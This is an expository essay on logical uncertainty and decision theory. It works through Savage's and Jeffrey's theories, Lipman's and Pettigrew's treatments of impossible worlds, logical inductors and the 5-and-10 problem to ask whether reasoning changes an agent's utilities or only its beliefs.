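# Logical uncertainty and whether thinking leaves an agent's preferences fixed

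## Fixed utility, changing beliefs and the assumption of logical omniscience

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. The definition of pi is enough, in principle, to work out whether its googolth digit is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), but nobody knows the answer. Bloom and Demski use this example in *Logical Uncertainty* and describe logical uncertainty as probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of beliefs, or about computations. Only calculation reduces it, whereas empirical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, can be removed only by observation.

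Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. In the standard theory, the agent's goals stay fixed while its beliefs change with the evidence, and it already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Without that last assumption, called logical omniscience, an agent can change its mind about what to do simply by thinking for longer. This raises the question of whether its preferences have changed or only its beliefs.

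### Expected utility

Leonard Savage gave the best-known version of the standard theory in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a walk in doubtful weather. Outcomes are the good or bad things that ultimately matter to the agent, such as a comfortable stroll or a miserable wet one. States are features of the world that the agent cannot control and may be unsure about, such as rain. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. For example, the act of leaving the umbrella at home leads to a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains, while taking it leads to a comfortable stroll either way.

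The agent has a credence in each state, which is the probability it assigns to that state at the time. It also has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of the utility of the outcome in that state times the credence in that state:

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s)

The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the very comfortable stroll (dry, without the umbrella) has utility 10, the comfortable one (with the umbrella) 6 and the wet one 0, and the agent's credence in rain is 0.3. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 6, so the agent should leave it at home.

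Now the agent looks out of the window and sees dark clouds. The usual rule for updating on such evidence is conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as a procedure in which the agent drops its credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Suppose the agent had given 0.24 to clouds with rain, 0.16 to clouds without rain, 0.06 to a clear sky with rain later and 0.54 to a clear sky and a dry day. Both clear-sky possibilities go to zero, and dividing the other two by their sum, 0.4, gives 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. Going without an umbrella is now worth only 4, so the agent takes the umbrella.

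The agent's choice has reversed, but its utilities are still 10, 6 and 0, so it minds getting wet only as much as it did before. In the usual picture, evidence changes an agent's credences but not its utilities.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function represents its beliefs, and a utility function represents its desires. The utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale, so multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 changes nothing about the agent. The agent's utilities really change only if the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes change.

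The proof depends on inferring an agent's beliefs from its bets. If an agent would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, it presumably thinks heads more likely. That inference fails if the prize is worth more when the coin lands heads, so Savage needed an axiom, State Neutrality, under which an outcome is equally good in whatever state it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a difficulty for this axiom with lemonade, which is better on a hot day than on a cold one. The remedy is to describe outcomes in more detail ("lemonade in hot weather") until the description includes everything that matters to the agent.

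Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 joins belief and desire more closely. Jeffrey gave every proposition a desirability, which is the average desirability of the ways it might come true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition holds. His theory therefore does not distinguish utility from expected utility. Under the matching theorem, which Ethan Bolker proved, the same preference ordering can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. So preferences alone may fail to separate an agent's beliefs from its desires, even without logical uncertainty. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adopts Jeffrey's formula but restores the separation by distinguishing utility in general, which depends partly on credences, from "intrinsic" utility, which attaches to combinations of the things the agent ultimately cares about. Intrinsic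 utility plays the role of Savage's utility function.

None of these results shows that utilities must stay fixed over time. The standard model has a rule for changing credences, conditionalization, but no counterpart for utilities. The textbook leaves open whether rationality constrains how basic desires change. Fixed utility is therefore a starting assumption, and it is a natural one if all learning is like observation, such as looking out of the window.

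### Where logical omniscience comes in

An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem of logical omniscience to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) found the assumption in decision theory's definition of a state, though it is not obvious there.

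A state is supposed to be a complete and consistent description of a way the world might be. An agent counts as knowing a fact when the fact holds in every one of its states, which loosely means that the agent gives it probability 1. If the agent knows the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference, these hold in every state. A consistent state cannot contain the axioms and the denial of something that follows from them, so every theorem also holds in every state. The agent therefore gives every theorem probability 1, including those that no mathematician has yet proved.

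Now let this agent sit down and prove a theorem T. When it conditionalizes on T, it finds no possibility to strike out, because T already held in all of them. In symbols, for any claim X,

P(X given T) = P(X and T) / P(T) = P(X),

since P(T) = 1. Every credence stays exactly where it was. Thinking can teach the agent nothing, and so the question of what thinking does to its preferences never arises.

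Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, describes the requirement as "immediate and permanent certainty in all logical truths", and real people constantly fall short of it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that any adult accepts, but almost nobody would win the money. Chess is a larger example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one player has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does, or both players can force a draw. Two ideal agents who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

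The idealisation is harmless for many purposes. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) points to the theory's first applications, such as judging from twenty tosses whether a coin is fair. In these cases the hypotheses and possible results are few, and anyone who understands the set-up can see the logical relations among them.

Assuming logical omniscience does harm when the calculations are too long for the agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine a player called Alexei who can hold an entire video game in his mind. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do in response to a given series of button presses. An agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment and cannot hold all of it in mind, and Demski and Garrabrant list logical uncertainty among the open problems for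 a theory of such agents. *New report* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, gives a simpler example, in which a reasoner knows a programming language and a program written in it, but not what the program will output.

### Savage's digit and Lipman's box

Savage (1967) raised this difficulty for his own theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, with the example of a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the bet could win. A sensible person would weigh that cost against the prize and perhaps decide not to compute the digit. But weighing them requires a credence about the digit strictly between 0 and 1, which the theory rules out.

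Savage asked whether anyone could improve the theory on this point, or whether the attempt would "entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe but am unable to demonstrate". Lipman quotes this remark and mentions one reason for worry, which is that an agent that chooses its calculations wisely seems to need to solve a harder problem than the one it started with, then a still harder one, and so on without end. Savage's pessimism now looks too strong, since Lipman proved that probabilities and utilities can represent such agents, and later researchers devised logical induction, a method of assigning credences to unfinished calculations.

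In Lipman's example, an agent must choose between $100 and a closed box. A rule written on a blackboard in front of the agent determines what the box contains. If the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, the box is empty, and otherwise it contains $200. The agent knows the rule and what a square root is, and lacks only the result of the calculation.

Lipman stipulates that the box holds $200 and does not specify the agent's credence. Suppose instead that the contents are left open and the agent has credence 0.9 that the box holds $200, which is reasonable if it knows of nothing that favours one of the ten digits over another. If its utility is linear in money, it values the box at 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 = 180 and takes it over the $100. A logically omniscient agent would value the box at exactly 200 or exactly 0. The digit is the same in every consistent state, so for that agent the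 box is the same act as a sure $200 or a sure nothing.

For the same reason, the wording on the blackboard affects the ordinary agent but not the omniscient one. If someone replaced the rule with a logically equivalent list of the values it generates, the ordinary agent would at once value the box at 0 or 200.

A second box contains nothing if a ten-sided die, already rolled and covered with a cup, shows 1, and $200 otherwise. The agent's credence that it contains the money is again 0.9, and the box's value is again 180. Savage's theory handles the die easily, because every face is consistent with what the agent knows, and the agent can learn the result by lifting the cup. But the agent has to calculate the digit of the square root, and nine of the ten digits it is considering are logically impossible. Pettigrew argues that the two kinds of learning have different inputs but the same sort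 of effect, since each lets the agent rule out possibilities it had left open. If he is right, there is at least a good prospect that the division between changing beliefs and fixed utilities also holds for an agent that learns by calculating.

A defender of omniscience would reply that the credence of 0.9 is itself irrational because it exposes the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts and that together are certain to lose it money. An agent with credence 0.1 that the digit is 1 will pay nearly $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the digit is 1. If the digit is not 1, that ticket loses in every consistent state. If the digit is 1, the opposite ticket, for which the agent would pay nearly $90, loses in every consistent state. Pettigrew counts the Dutch book among the best arguments for omniscience, but sets against it the case of a first-year logic student who is testing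 a formula with a truth table. The student begins unsure and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true, which is surely not irrational.

The student seems the better guide here. If someone's credences in rain and in no rain add up to more than 1, a bookmaker who knows those credences can exploit them without knowing anything about the weather. But the bookmaker has to know the digit to exploit the agent in front of the box.

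### What "preferences" can mean

Suppose the agent does the arithmetic before it chooses. Whether this changes its preferences depends on what "preferences" means. The word can refer to the agent's utility function, its valuations (the expected utility it assigns to each option at a given time), or its ranking of the options by those valuations.

| | Before calculating | Digit is not 1 | Digit is 1 |
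|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of $0, $100 and $200 | 0, 100, 200 | 0, 100, 200 | 0, 100, 200 |
| Valuation of the box | 180 | 200 | 0 |
| Ranking | box above $100 | box above $100 | $100 above box |

For the utility function, the question is whether thinking alone, with no new observation, can change how much an agent values one outcome relative to another. In the box example it does not, because the outcomes are sums of money and the agent already knows what each sum is worth to it. The answer is less clear for an agent that must calculate how good an outcome is. Its rule for scoring outcomes might stay the same while its estimate of the score changes.

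Valuations do change, as when the box goes from 180 to either 200 or 0. The question is whether changes in credence fully explain this. For the box they do, because replacing 0.9 with 1 or 0 gives exactly the new value.

The ranking stays the same after the calculation if the digit is not 1 and reverses if it is. Whether a reversal means that the agent now wants something different depends on what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains a choice. They can say that this agent wanted money all along. Under revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose, so the reversal is a change of preference by definition.

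An agent's utility function can also change without changing how the agent ranks its options. Suppose the agent doesn't calculate the digit, but lowers the utility it assigns to $200 from 200 to 150, while keeping the utility of $100 at 100. It now values the box at 0.9 × 150 = 135, which is still more than 100, so it still takes the box. Someone who observed only this choice could not tell that the utility function had changed.

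## Listing the possibilities an agent has not yet ruled out by reasoning

The agent in front of the box lists ten possible digits, although logic excludes nine of them. The Dutch book argument seems to rule out such a list, but in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that this conclusion depends on which worlds count as possible.

### Hacking's answer to the Dutch book

A loss is certain if it happens in every possible world, so anyone who uses the Dutch book argument must first decide which worlds count as possible. The usual choice is the logically possible worlds. Pettigrew, who has extended Hacking's idea, examines this choice by considering other sets. If only the actual world counted, everyone who lost a bet would have been irrational to make it, which confuses rationality with luck.

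A larger set contains all the ways things could really have been. Stokely Carmichael, the American civil rights activist, later took the name Kwame Ture. Suppose someone who doesn't know this pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if Carmichael was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker, and another $60 for a ticket worth $100 if Ture was not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer is certain to lose $20. But the buyer only lacks a fact and has not reasoned badly.

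Unfinished reasoning can also leave possibilities open. A person who has never seen a proof that there are infinitely many primes may not have ruled out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes. On Pettigrew's rough account, rationality means doing the best one can with limited resources, as judged from one's own perspective. A certain loss therefore shows that an agent is irrational only if it occurs in all of the agent's personally possible worlds, which are those the agent has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. In the box example, a ticket on the digit being 1 wins in some of these worlds, so buying it is not a certain loss from the agent's perspective.

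Pettigrew requires only that each world on the list make every sentence in which the agent has a credence either true or false. He takes no view on what an impossible world is. The Dutch book argument then supports a weaker rule than the usual one. There must be some way to assign weights that add up to 1 to the personally possible worlds, so that the agent's credence in each sentence equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true.

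How strict this rule is depends on how far the agent has reasoned. Suppose it has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, and C is in fact "A or B".

| What the agent has worked out | Worlds left | What its credences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Any values from 0 to 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | C at least as high as A and as B, and no higher than their sum |
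| C is "A or B", and A and B cannot both be true | 3 | C equal to the sum of A and B |

In the first row, the agent may even be less confident of C than of A. Dogramaci objected that a rule like this is empty, because for any proposition, someone might not have ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that the rule still constrains each person by what they have worked out, even though there is no sentence that everybody must be certain of. For example, he has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he would be irrational if a lapse left him with credence 0.5 in it.

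### Updating by discarding worlds

The rule so far covers credences at a single time. Pettigrew adds a rule for changing them after a piece of reasoning. Take an agent that knows C is "A or B" and has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". It is about to finish a truth table that will tell it whether A and B are both true. Only one set of weights fits its three credences:

| World | Weight before | If A and B are both true | If they are not both true |
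|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 0 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 0 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 0 | 3/10 |

The credence in A, for example, is 2/12 + 1/12 = 1/4. If the agent learns from the table that A and B are not both true, it discards the first world and divides the other weights by their total, 10/12. Its new credences are 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". If it learns instead that both are true, all three credences become 1.

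The agent updated as if it had assigned weights to the worlds and then discarded some of them. This is called superconditioning. It resembles conditionalization, except that the agent had no credence in the sentence "A and B" to conditionalize on. An updating plan counts as superconditioning if the same assignment of weights can yield both the agent's credences before the reasoning and, once the excluded worlds are removed, its credences afterwards. Pettigrew proves that an agent with any other plan is vulnerable to a series of bets, some made before the reasoning and some after, that together lose money in every personally possible world.

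The rule doesn't always give a single answer, because different weights may fit the same credences. Before the agent noticed that C is "A or B", eight worlds were open, and its credences in A, B and C might again have been 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. If all the weight was already on the four worlds in which C is true exactly when "A or B" is, noticing the connection leaves its credences unchanged. If the agent had been treating the three sentences as independent, those four worlds held only 10/16 of the weight, and its credences become 3/10, 8/10 and 9/10. A ticket that pays $100 if C is true was worth $75 to the agent before the discovery. Afterwards it is worth $75 on the first assignment of weights and $90 on the second, and both are rational.

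So an agent's utilities and stated credences may not determine how its valuations should change when it thinks. Someone checking whether only the agent's beliefs had changed would have to allow for a range of results or find out more about how it had weighted the worlds.

It also matters which sentences the worlds settle. Pettigrew takes up a case that the philosopher Daniel Garber discussed in 1983. Astronomers already knew of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein worked out that his theory of gravity entailed it, and finding this entailment seemed to support the theory. Suppose the worlds settle only whether the theory is true and whether the anomaly exists. A physicist who is already certain that the anomaly exists gives no weight to a world where the theory is true and the anomaly is absent, so ruling out that world does not change the weights of the others.

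Garber's solution was to add the sentence "the theory entails the anomaly". Suppose the physicist gives a weight of 0.1 to the theory being true and entailing the anomaly, 0.2 to it being true and not entailing the anomaly, 0.1 to it being false and entailing the anomaly, and 0.6 to it being false and not entailing the anomaly. The physicist's credence in the theory is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Proving the entailment leaves only the two possibilities with weight 0.1, so the credence rises to 0.5. Without the added sentence, the same proof would not have changed the credence.

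### Deriving the list from an agent's choices

Pettigrew takes the list of worlds as given and does not specify exactly when reasoning counts as ruling one out. Lipman instead starts with the agent's choices and derives the list from them.

Lipman gives three reasons against simply adding impossible states to Savage's theory and leaving the rest alone. First, Savage's agent must compare every possible act, and adding states adds acts. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of the square root of 2, and thinks each could be any numeral, there are at least 100,000 states. It would be odd to model limited reasoning by giving the agent so many more acts to compare. Second, it is unclear which impossible states to include, for example whether to include one where 200 times 1 is not 200. Third, Savage relies on preferences conditional on any event. Nobody would expect an agent choosing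 among three envelopes to have sensible preferences on learning that the first holds $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first.

Lipman's own construction avoids all three problems:

1. Start with a stock of statements and the sets of them that are logically consistent. The largest consistent sets are the possible worlds.
2. For each consistent set, record how the agent would rank the ordinary acts if it received that information and then thought about it in whatever way it chose. These conditional preferences are the raw material of the theory.
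3. Look for sets that are logically equivalent but lead to different preferences. The agent has missed the equivalence, so add an impossible world in which one set is true and the other is not.
4. Work out which information tells the agent more. One set tells it at least as much as another if the agent treats the two as equivalent, or if the first implies the second and adding the second would leave the agent's preferences unchanged. Choose the worlds so that whenever one set tells the agent at least as much as another, every world where the first holds is also a world where the second holds.
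5. Find a probability for each world, a utility function, and a payoff for each act in each impossible world, so that the resulting expected utilities reproduce the recorded preferences.

In the box example, suppose the box holds $200. A cautious agent that sees only the rule on the blackboard takes the $100, but it takes the box if told that the box holds $200. Because the agent chooses differently on equivalent information, step 3 adds a world where the rule is as written and the box is empty. An ideal reasoner would not need that world, but this agent's taking the $100 makes sense only if that world is on its list.

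The theorem gives conditions under which the construction works. The first, representability, requires that a numerical scale can represent the agent's preferences after each piece of information, which rules out circular preferences. The second, consistency, concerns step 4. If one piece of information is at least as informative to the agent as a second, and the second is at least as informative as a third, the first must be at least as informative as the third. A piece of information must also be at least as informative to the agent as several statements together exactly when it is at least as informative as each of them separately.

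Lipman proves that both conditions are necessary, and that they are sufficient if either the stock of statements includes at least one contradiction or the agent satisfies "weak state independence". Under weak state independence, an agent that recognises which possible world it is in ranks acts only by their outcomes in that world, on a utility scale with no top, bottom or gaps.

Lipman admits two limits. Many different lists can fit the same preferences, and the requirement on chains of information excludes an agent with a fixed amount of time to think. The second limit is a serious gap, since most real reasoners have deadlines. Such an agent might have time to deduce a second fact from a first, or a third from the second, but given only the first, it would run out of time before reaching the third.

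### "Same utility, new beliefs" depends on the list

Suppose the cautious agent assigns utilities of 0, 95 and 100 to $0, $100 and $200, and has credence 0.9 that the box holds $200. It values the box at 90, so it chooses the $100. Then it calculates the digit, finds that the box holds $200, and chooses the box instead. If its list of possibilities includes the impossible world where the box is empty, its utilities have stayed the same and its credence that the box holds $200 has risen from 0.9 to 1.

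If we describe the same agent using only consistent worlds, the choice in every world is between $100 and $200. The agent first preferred $100 to $200, then preferred $200 to $100. Its beliefs about the payoffs cannot have changed, so its utilities must have. The agent's behaviour is the same in both descriptions. Whether thinking changed its utilities or its beliefs depends on the list of possibilities, so a description of the agent must include that list along with its credences and utility function.

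The first description is plainly better, but the agent's preferences alone don't establish this. Lipman's proof shows how much freedom they leave in choosing a description. When the stock of statements includes a contradiction, the proof always values each dollar at one unit of utility and gives every world the same probability, whatever the agent's preferences. It fits those preferences by choosing the payoffs in the impossible worlds.

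The construction can represent an agent that reasons perfectly and always prefers less money to more as one that wants more money but has peculiar beliefs. It pairs each possible world with an impossible copy, and it can set the payoff in the copy at minus twice the real one. The agent then values $100 at the average of 100 and −200, which is −50, and $200 at the average of 200 and −400, which is −100, so it picks the $100.

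Weak state independence rules out that trick by requiring the utility function to rank sums of money as the agent does when it recognises the world it is in. But this condition fixes only the order of the sums. If a utility of x for x dollars satisfies it, so does a utility of x cubed. The step from $100 to $200 is worth the same as the step from $0 to $100 on the first scale, and seven times as much on the second. Savage's axioms would let an observer tell these two utility functions apart.

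Lipman notes that adding worlds can also turn even a perfect reasoner that violates the sure-thing principle in Savage's theory into an expected-utility maximiser. Roughly, the principle is that an agent should prefer one act to another if it would prefer that act both on learning that some event occurs and on learning that it does not.

With this much freedom, an observer could reconcile any behaviour with the claim that utilities never change. To prevent this, the observer must restrict the list and the payoffs using something other than the choices they are supposed to explain. Lipman leaves the payoffs in impossible worlds unrestricted and suggests that others look for natural restrictions. In the box example, the payoffs are easy to restrict because the blackboard gives one for each digit. Pettigrew's definition restricts the list, since a world belongs on it only if the agent has not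 in fact ruled that world out. Judging whether an agent's goal has changed therefore requires some knowledge of its calculations as well as its choices.

### How much an agent should have ruled out

One objection to personally possible worlds is that they bring back the original problem. A theorem may be true in all logically possible worlds without anyone knowing it. If a sentence could likewise be true in all of an agent's personally possible worlds without the agent realising it, demanding certainty in that sentence would be too much. Pettigrew replies that this cannot happen. A sentence is true in all these worlds only if the agent's own thinking has ruled out the worlds where it is false, and he holds that an agent always realises when they have done this.

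The reply is convincing when a single proof rules out all the other worlds at once, but weaker when an agent rules them out in pieces. A well-known proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. One half covers the case where √2 to the power √2 is rational, and the other half covers the case where it is irrational. Someone might prove the two halves on different days and never put them together. Their list would then contain no world where the claim is false, yet they might still be unsure of it. Lipman's consistency condition excludes the same kind of case, and he concedes that it is "quite plausible" for two pieces of information to tell an agent more together than they do separately.

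A different objection, from Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, is that the theory is too permissive. Hacking set no minimum on what an agent must have ruled out, so an agent that never reasons could give high credence to a blatant contradiction and still count as rational. Pettigrew answers that an agent is open to criticism if it skips a calculation whose expected benefit to its later choices outweighs the time and effort it takes, a test he draws from I. J. Good's theorem on free information. By this test, a logic lecturer who doubts an elementary law is irrational, but a first-year student who doubts it may not be, because the proof would be slow and difficult for them.

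A more direct approach would be to restrict the impossible worlds themselves. One could require them to obey some weaker logic, but the agent would then be omniscient about that logic, which is also beyond real people. Or one could require each world to contain every obvious consequence of what is true in it. Skipper and Bjerring show that this second proposal leads to full omniscience. Suppose A is true in a world and B is not, although B follows from A by a long proof in which each line follows obviously from earlier ones. Since the world contains the start of the proof but not the end, at some step it must contain the earlier lines but not the line that obviously follows from them. A world that contains every obvious consequence of what is true in it therefore contains every logical consequence as well.

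Skipper and Bjerring conclude that an agent's limited competence has to be represented by what the agent can do next, not by its worlds. They allow worlds of any degree of disorder, including worlds that leave some sentences undecided. The agent can then take up to n reasoning steps, each applying one rule from a chosen set. An agent with credence 0.7 that it is raining may have no particular credence that it is raining or snowing, but one step is enough to bring that credence to at least 0.7. If n is zero, the agent cannot reason at all. If the rules are complete, the agent approaches omniscience as n grows without limit.

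This model can represent the agent with a deadline. Suppose the only rule is that one may infer either part of an "and" sentence. An agent limited to one step can get from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to "A and B", or from "A and B" to A. It cannot get from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to A, because that takes two steps. The model can also represent the person with the two half-proofs, because putting the halves together takes a step that the person has not yet made.

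A drawback of the model is that reasoning can raise the agent's credence in an ordinary sentence but never lower it, because reasoning only adds sentences to the agent's worlds and each world keeps its old probability. Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 that the box holds $200 and then works out that the digit is 1. Its credence that the box is empty rises to 1, but its credence that the box holds $200 stays at 0.9. To change its choice for the right reason, the agent must also discard the worlds that have turned out to contradict themselves and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as superconditioning does. Pettigrew regards the model and superconditioning as complementary, since the model describes how an agent reaches a conclusion and superconditioning describes how it should update afterwards.

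The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the step model describes which conclusions an agent can reach with its resources, but not which ones it should reach. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a theory of rationality probably shouldn't demand every inference within reach, because an agent that drew them all would fill its mind with trivialities, like an investigator who collected every available piece of evidence. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because an agent in front of the box still has to decide whether to calculate the digit. Pettigrew's comparison of benefits and drawbacks applies to that decision, and its result depends on how much the agent cares about the money.

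## Defining a goal whose value must be calculated, and choosing by it

The most direct way to keep an agent's goal fixed while its beliefs change is to define the goal as a formula for a number and never edit the formula. The agent may not know the number, so it uses an estimate, which it revises as it calculates.

### Utility as a fixed formula

A logically uncertain variable (LUV) is a formula that provably defines exactly one number, which the agent may not yet have calculated. Let U be the LUV that expresses the goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent's credences at each stage n of its thinking come from a logical inductor, a sequence of credences in logical sentences that no efficiently computable betting strategy with limited risk can exploit without bound. For each available action a, the agent works out E_n[U | a], its estimate at stage n of what U would be if it took a. It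 then takes the action with the highest estimate.

The estimate comes from ordinary credences in sentences. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into k equal steps, and average the agent's credences that U exceeds the bottom of each step:

E_n[U | a] = (1/k) × Σ P_n(U > i/k given a), for i from 0 to k − 1

With ten steps, the agent averages its credences that U is above 0, above 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. If it is certain that U is 0.5, the first five credences are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.5.

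In the box example, let U be the money the agent receives divided by 200. Taking the $100 makes U 0.5 for certain. Taking the box makes U 1 if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is not 1, and 0 if it is. The agent's credence that the box holds $200 starts at 0.9, so it estimates U for the box at 0.9, or $180.

Now suppose the agent looks for the digit with a quick method that is right 60% of the time and whose errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. The method returns 1. Beforehand, the probability that the digit was 1 and the method would return 1 was 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The probability that the digit was something else and the method would still return 1 was 0.9 × 0.4/9 = 0.04. The agent's credence that the digit is 1 therefore rises to 0.6, and its credence that the box holds $200 falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The agent now values the box at $80 instead of $180, so it takes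 the $100.

The agent has changed its mind about what to do without observing anything new about the world or changing its goal. Its utility function U is still the money divided by 200. The other two things that "preferences" can mean have changed. Its valuation of the box is different and its ranking has reversed, both because 0.4 replaced 0.9 in the same calculation.

### What the designer has to decide

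Someone who gives an agent a goal in this way must first decide what the formula refers to. In the box example, it should refer to the money. If it referred to the agent's estimate of the money when it stops thinking, the agent would score 0.9 by taking the box at once, whatever was inside. The quick method would then lower the agent's score by lowering its estimate.

How the goal is worded also matters, as it did with the rule on the blackboard, because an agent that has not done the calculation can value two equivalent formulas differently. A logical inductor will eventually treat the two formulas alike, but this may take a very long time. Until then, two designers who write down provably equal goals can build agents that choose differently.

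The formula must also provably have exactly one value. "The number of steps this program runs before it halts" doesn't qualify if nobody has proved that the program halts, because a program that runs forever has no such number. "One divided by the number of steps, or 0 if the program never halts" has a value in either case, and that value is always between 0 and 1. Keeping U within limits prevents a tiny credence in an enormous payoff from outweighing everything else. For example, a one-in-a-million credence in a billion-dollar prize would add $1,000 to an option's expected value.

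The agent must still decide how long to calculate before it acts. In the box example, finding the digit with certainty is worth $10 at the start. The agent would have a 0.9 chance of getting $200 and a 0.1 chance of switching to the $100, for an average of $190 instead of $180. The quick method is worth only $2. But once the quick method has returned a 1, finding the true digit is worth $40, because the agent would otherwise take the $100, and knowing the digit would raise its expected payoff to 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = $140. The value of computation is this gain minus the cost of the calculation, so an agent that was right not to calculate the true digit at first may be right to do so after a surprising partial result.

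*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes two older approaches to the problem. I. J. Good distinguished perfect, or "type I", rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and effort of thinking. Herbert Simon studied agents that deliberate until they find an option that meets a preset "aspiration level". If that level were $150, Simon's agent would take the box immediately at $180, but would keep calculating after the quick method returned a 1, because neither option would then be good enough.

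Neither approach gives a designer an estimate of how much calculation a given problem will need, and logical induction doesn't either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the lack of such estimates among the theory's gaps. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer go further and argue that no theory could give the best way to use, say, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. The designer could instead search for the best program that fits the agent's hardware, as Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed. The agent then wouldn't have to decide how long to think, but the designer would have to choose the program, which is usually hard.

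### The 5-and-10 problem

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an agent can still choose badly forever, even if its designer has handled all of this well and its goal is very simple. The agent repeatedly chooses between 5 and 10, and its utility is the number it takes divided by 10, so taking 5 gives 0.5 and taking 10 gives 1. At each stage n, it takes 5 if E_n[U | 5] is higher than E_n[U | 10], and otherwise takes 10.

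One would expect the agent to settle on 10. For some logical inductors it settles on 5, and the reason lies in how a logical inductor forms its credences. They are prices in a market where simple programs, called traders, bet on sentences. A conditional expectation is the price of a conditional contract, a bet that the market cancels and refunds if its condition turns out false. Garrabrant imagines a market in which one trader starts with most of the money:

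1. The trader bets until the price of U given 5 is about 0.5 and the price of U given 10 is about 0. Nobody else has enough money to move these prices much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5.
3. Its utility is 0.5, as the first price predicted, so the trader loses nothing on those contracts.
4. The agent did not take 10, so the market refunds the contracts that depended on it. The trader loses nothing on these either, and can do the same in the next round.

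The price of 0 for taking 10 is far too low, but it keeps the agent from taking 10, the one action that would show the price is wrong, so the trader never loses money on it. A rival trader that knows the truth can buy contracts on 10 very cheaply, but it gets its money back every time and makes no profit. The false price therefore doesn't break the rule that defines a logical inductor, which is that no efficiently computable betting strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits.

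In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat likens this sort of reasoning to worst-case analysis. Logical inductors are too complicated to follow in detail, so researchers ask what a rich and hostile trader could do. Eisenstat thinks it is hard to say whether such cases correspond to real problems in very capable agents. The example shows that an agent can fail on a trivial problem even if it meets the definition of a logical inductor and has a clear, fixed goal, but it doesn't show that such agents usually fail.

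### A fixed goal and a bad choice

Anyone who watched this agent take 5 a thousand times would conclude that it prefers 5, and revealed preference theory makes that conclusion true by definition. Now suppose a second agent's utility is 15 minus the number it takes, divided by 10. It also takes 5 every time, but for this agent 5 really is better.

If someone forced both agents to take 10 repeatedly, they would eventually behave differently. The first agent would get a utility of 1 where its market had predicted 0, so the rich trader would lose money on every contract. Once the trader ran out of money, the agent would start choosing 10 by itself. The second agent would get 0.5, have no error to correct, and go back to 5. Bad choices are therefore weak evidence that an agent's goal has changed, at least until it has experienced the alternatives.

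The difficulty extends beyond logical induction, because any agent that chooses by conditional expectation needs beliefs about what would happen if it took actions it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that if an agent and its environment are deterministic, and the agent's beliefs are accurate enough, every action but one has probability zero, and conditioning on any of the others means dividing by zero. Adding a little uncertainty makes the division possible but may give a misleading answer. For example, if an agent would take the best action only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits, then when it supposes that it takes that action, it would conclude that it is broken and pay a large sum to have itself reset.

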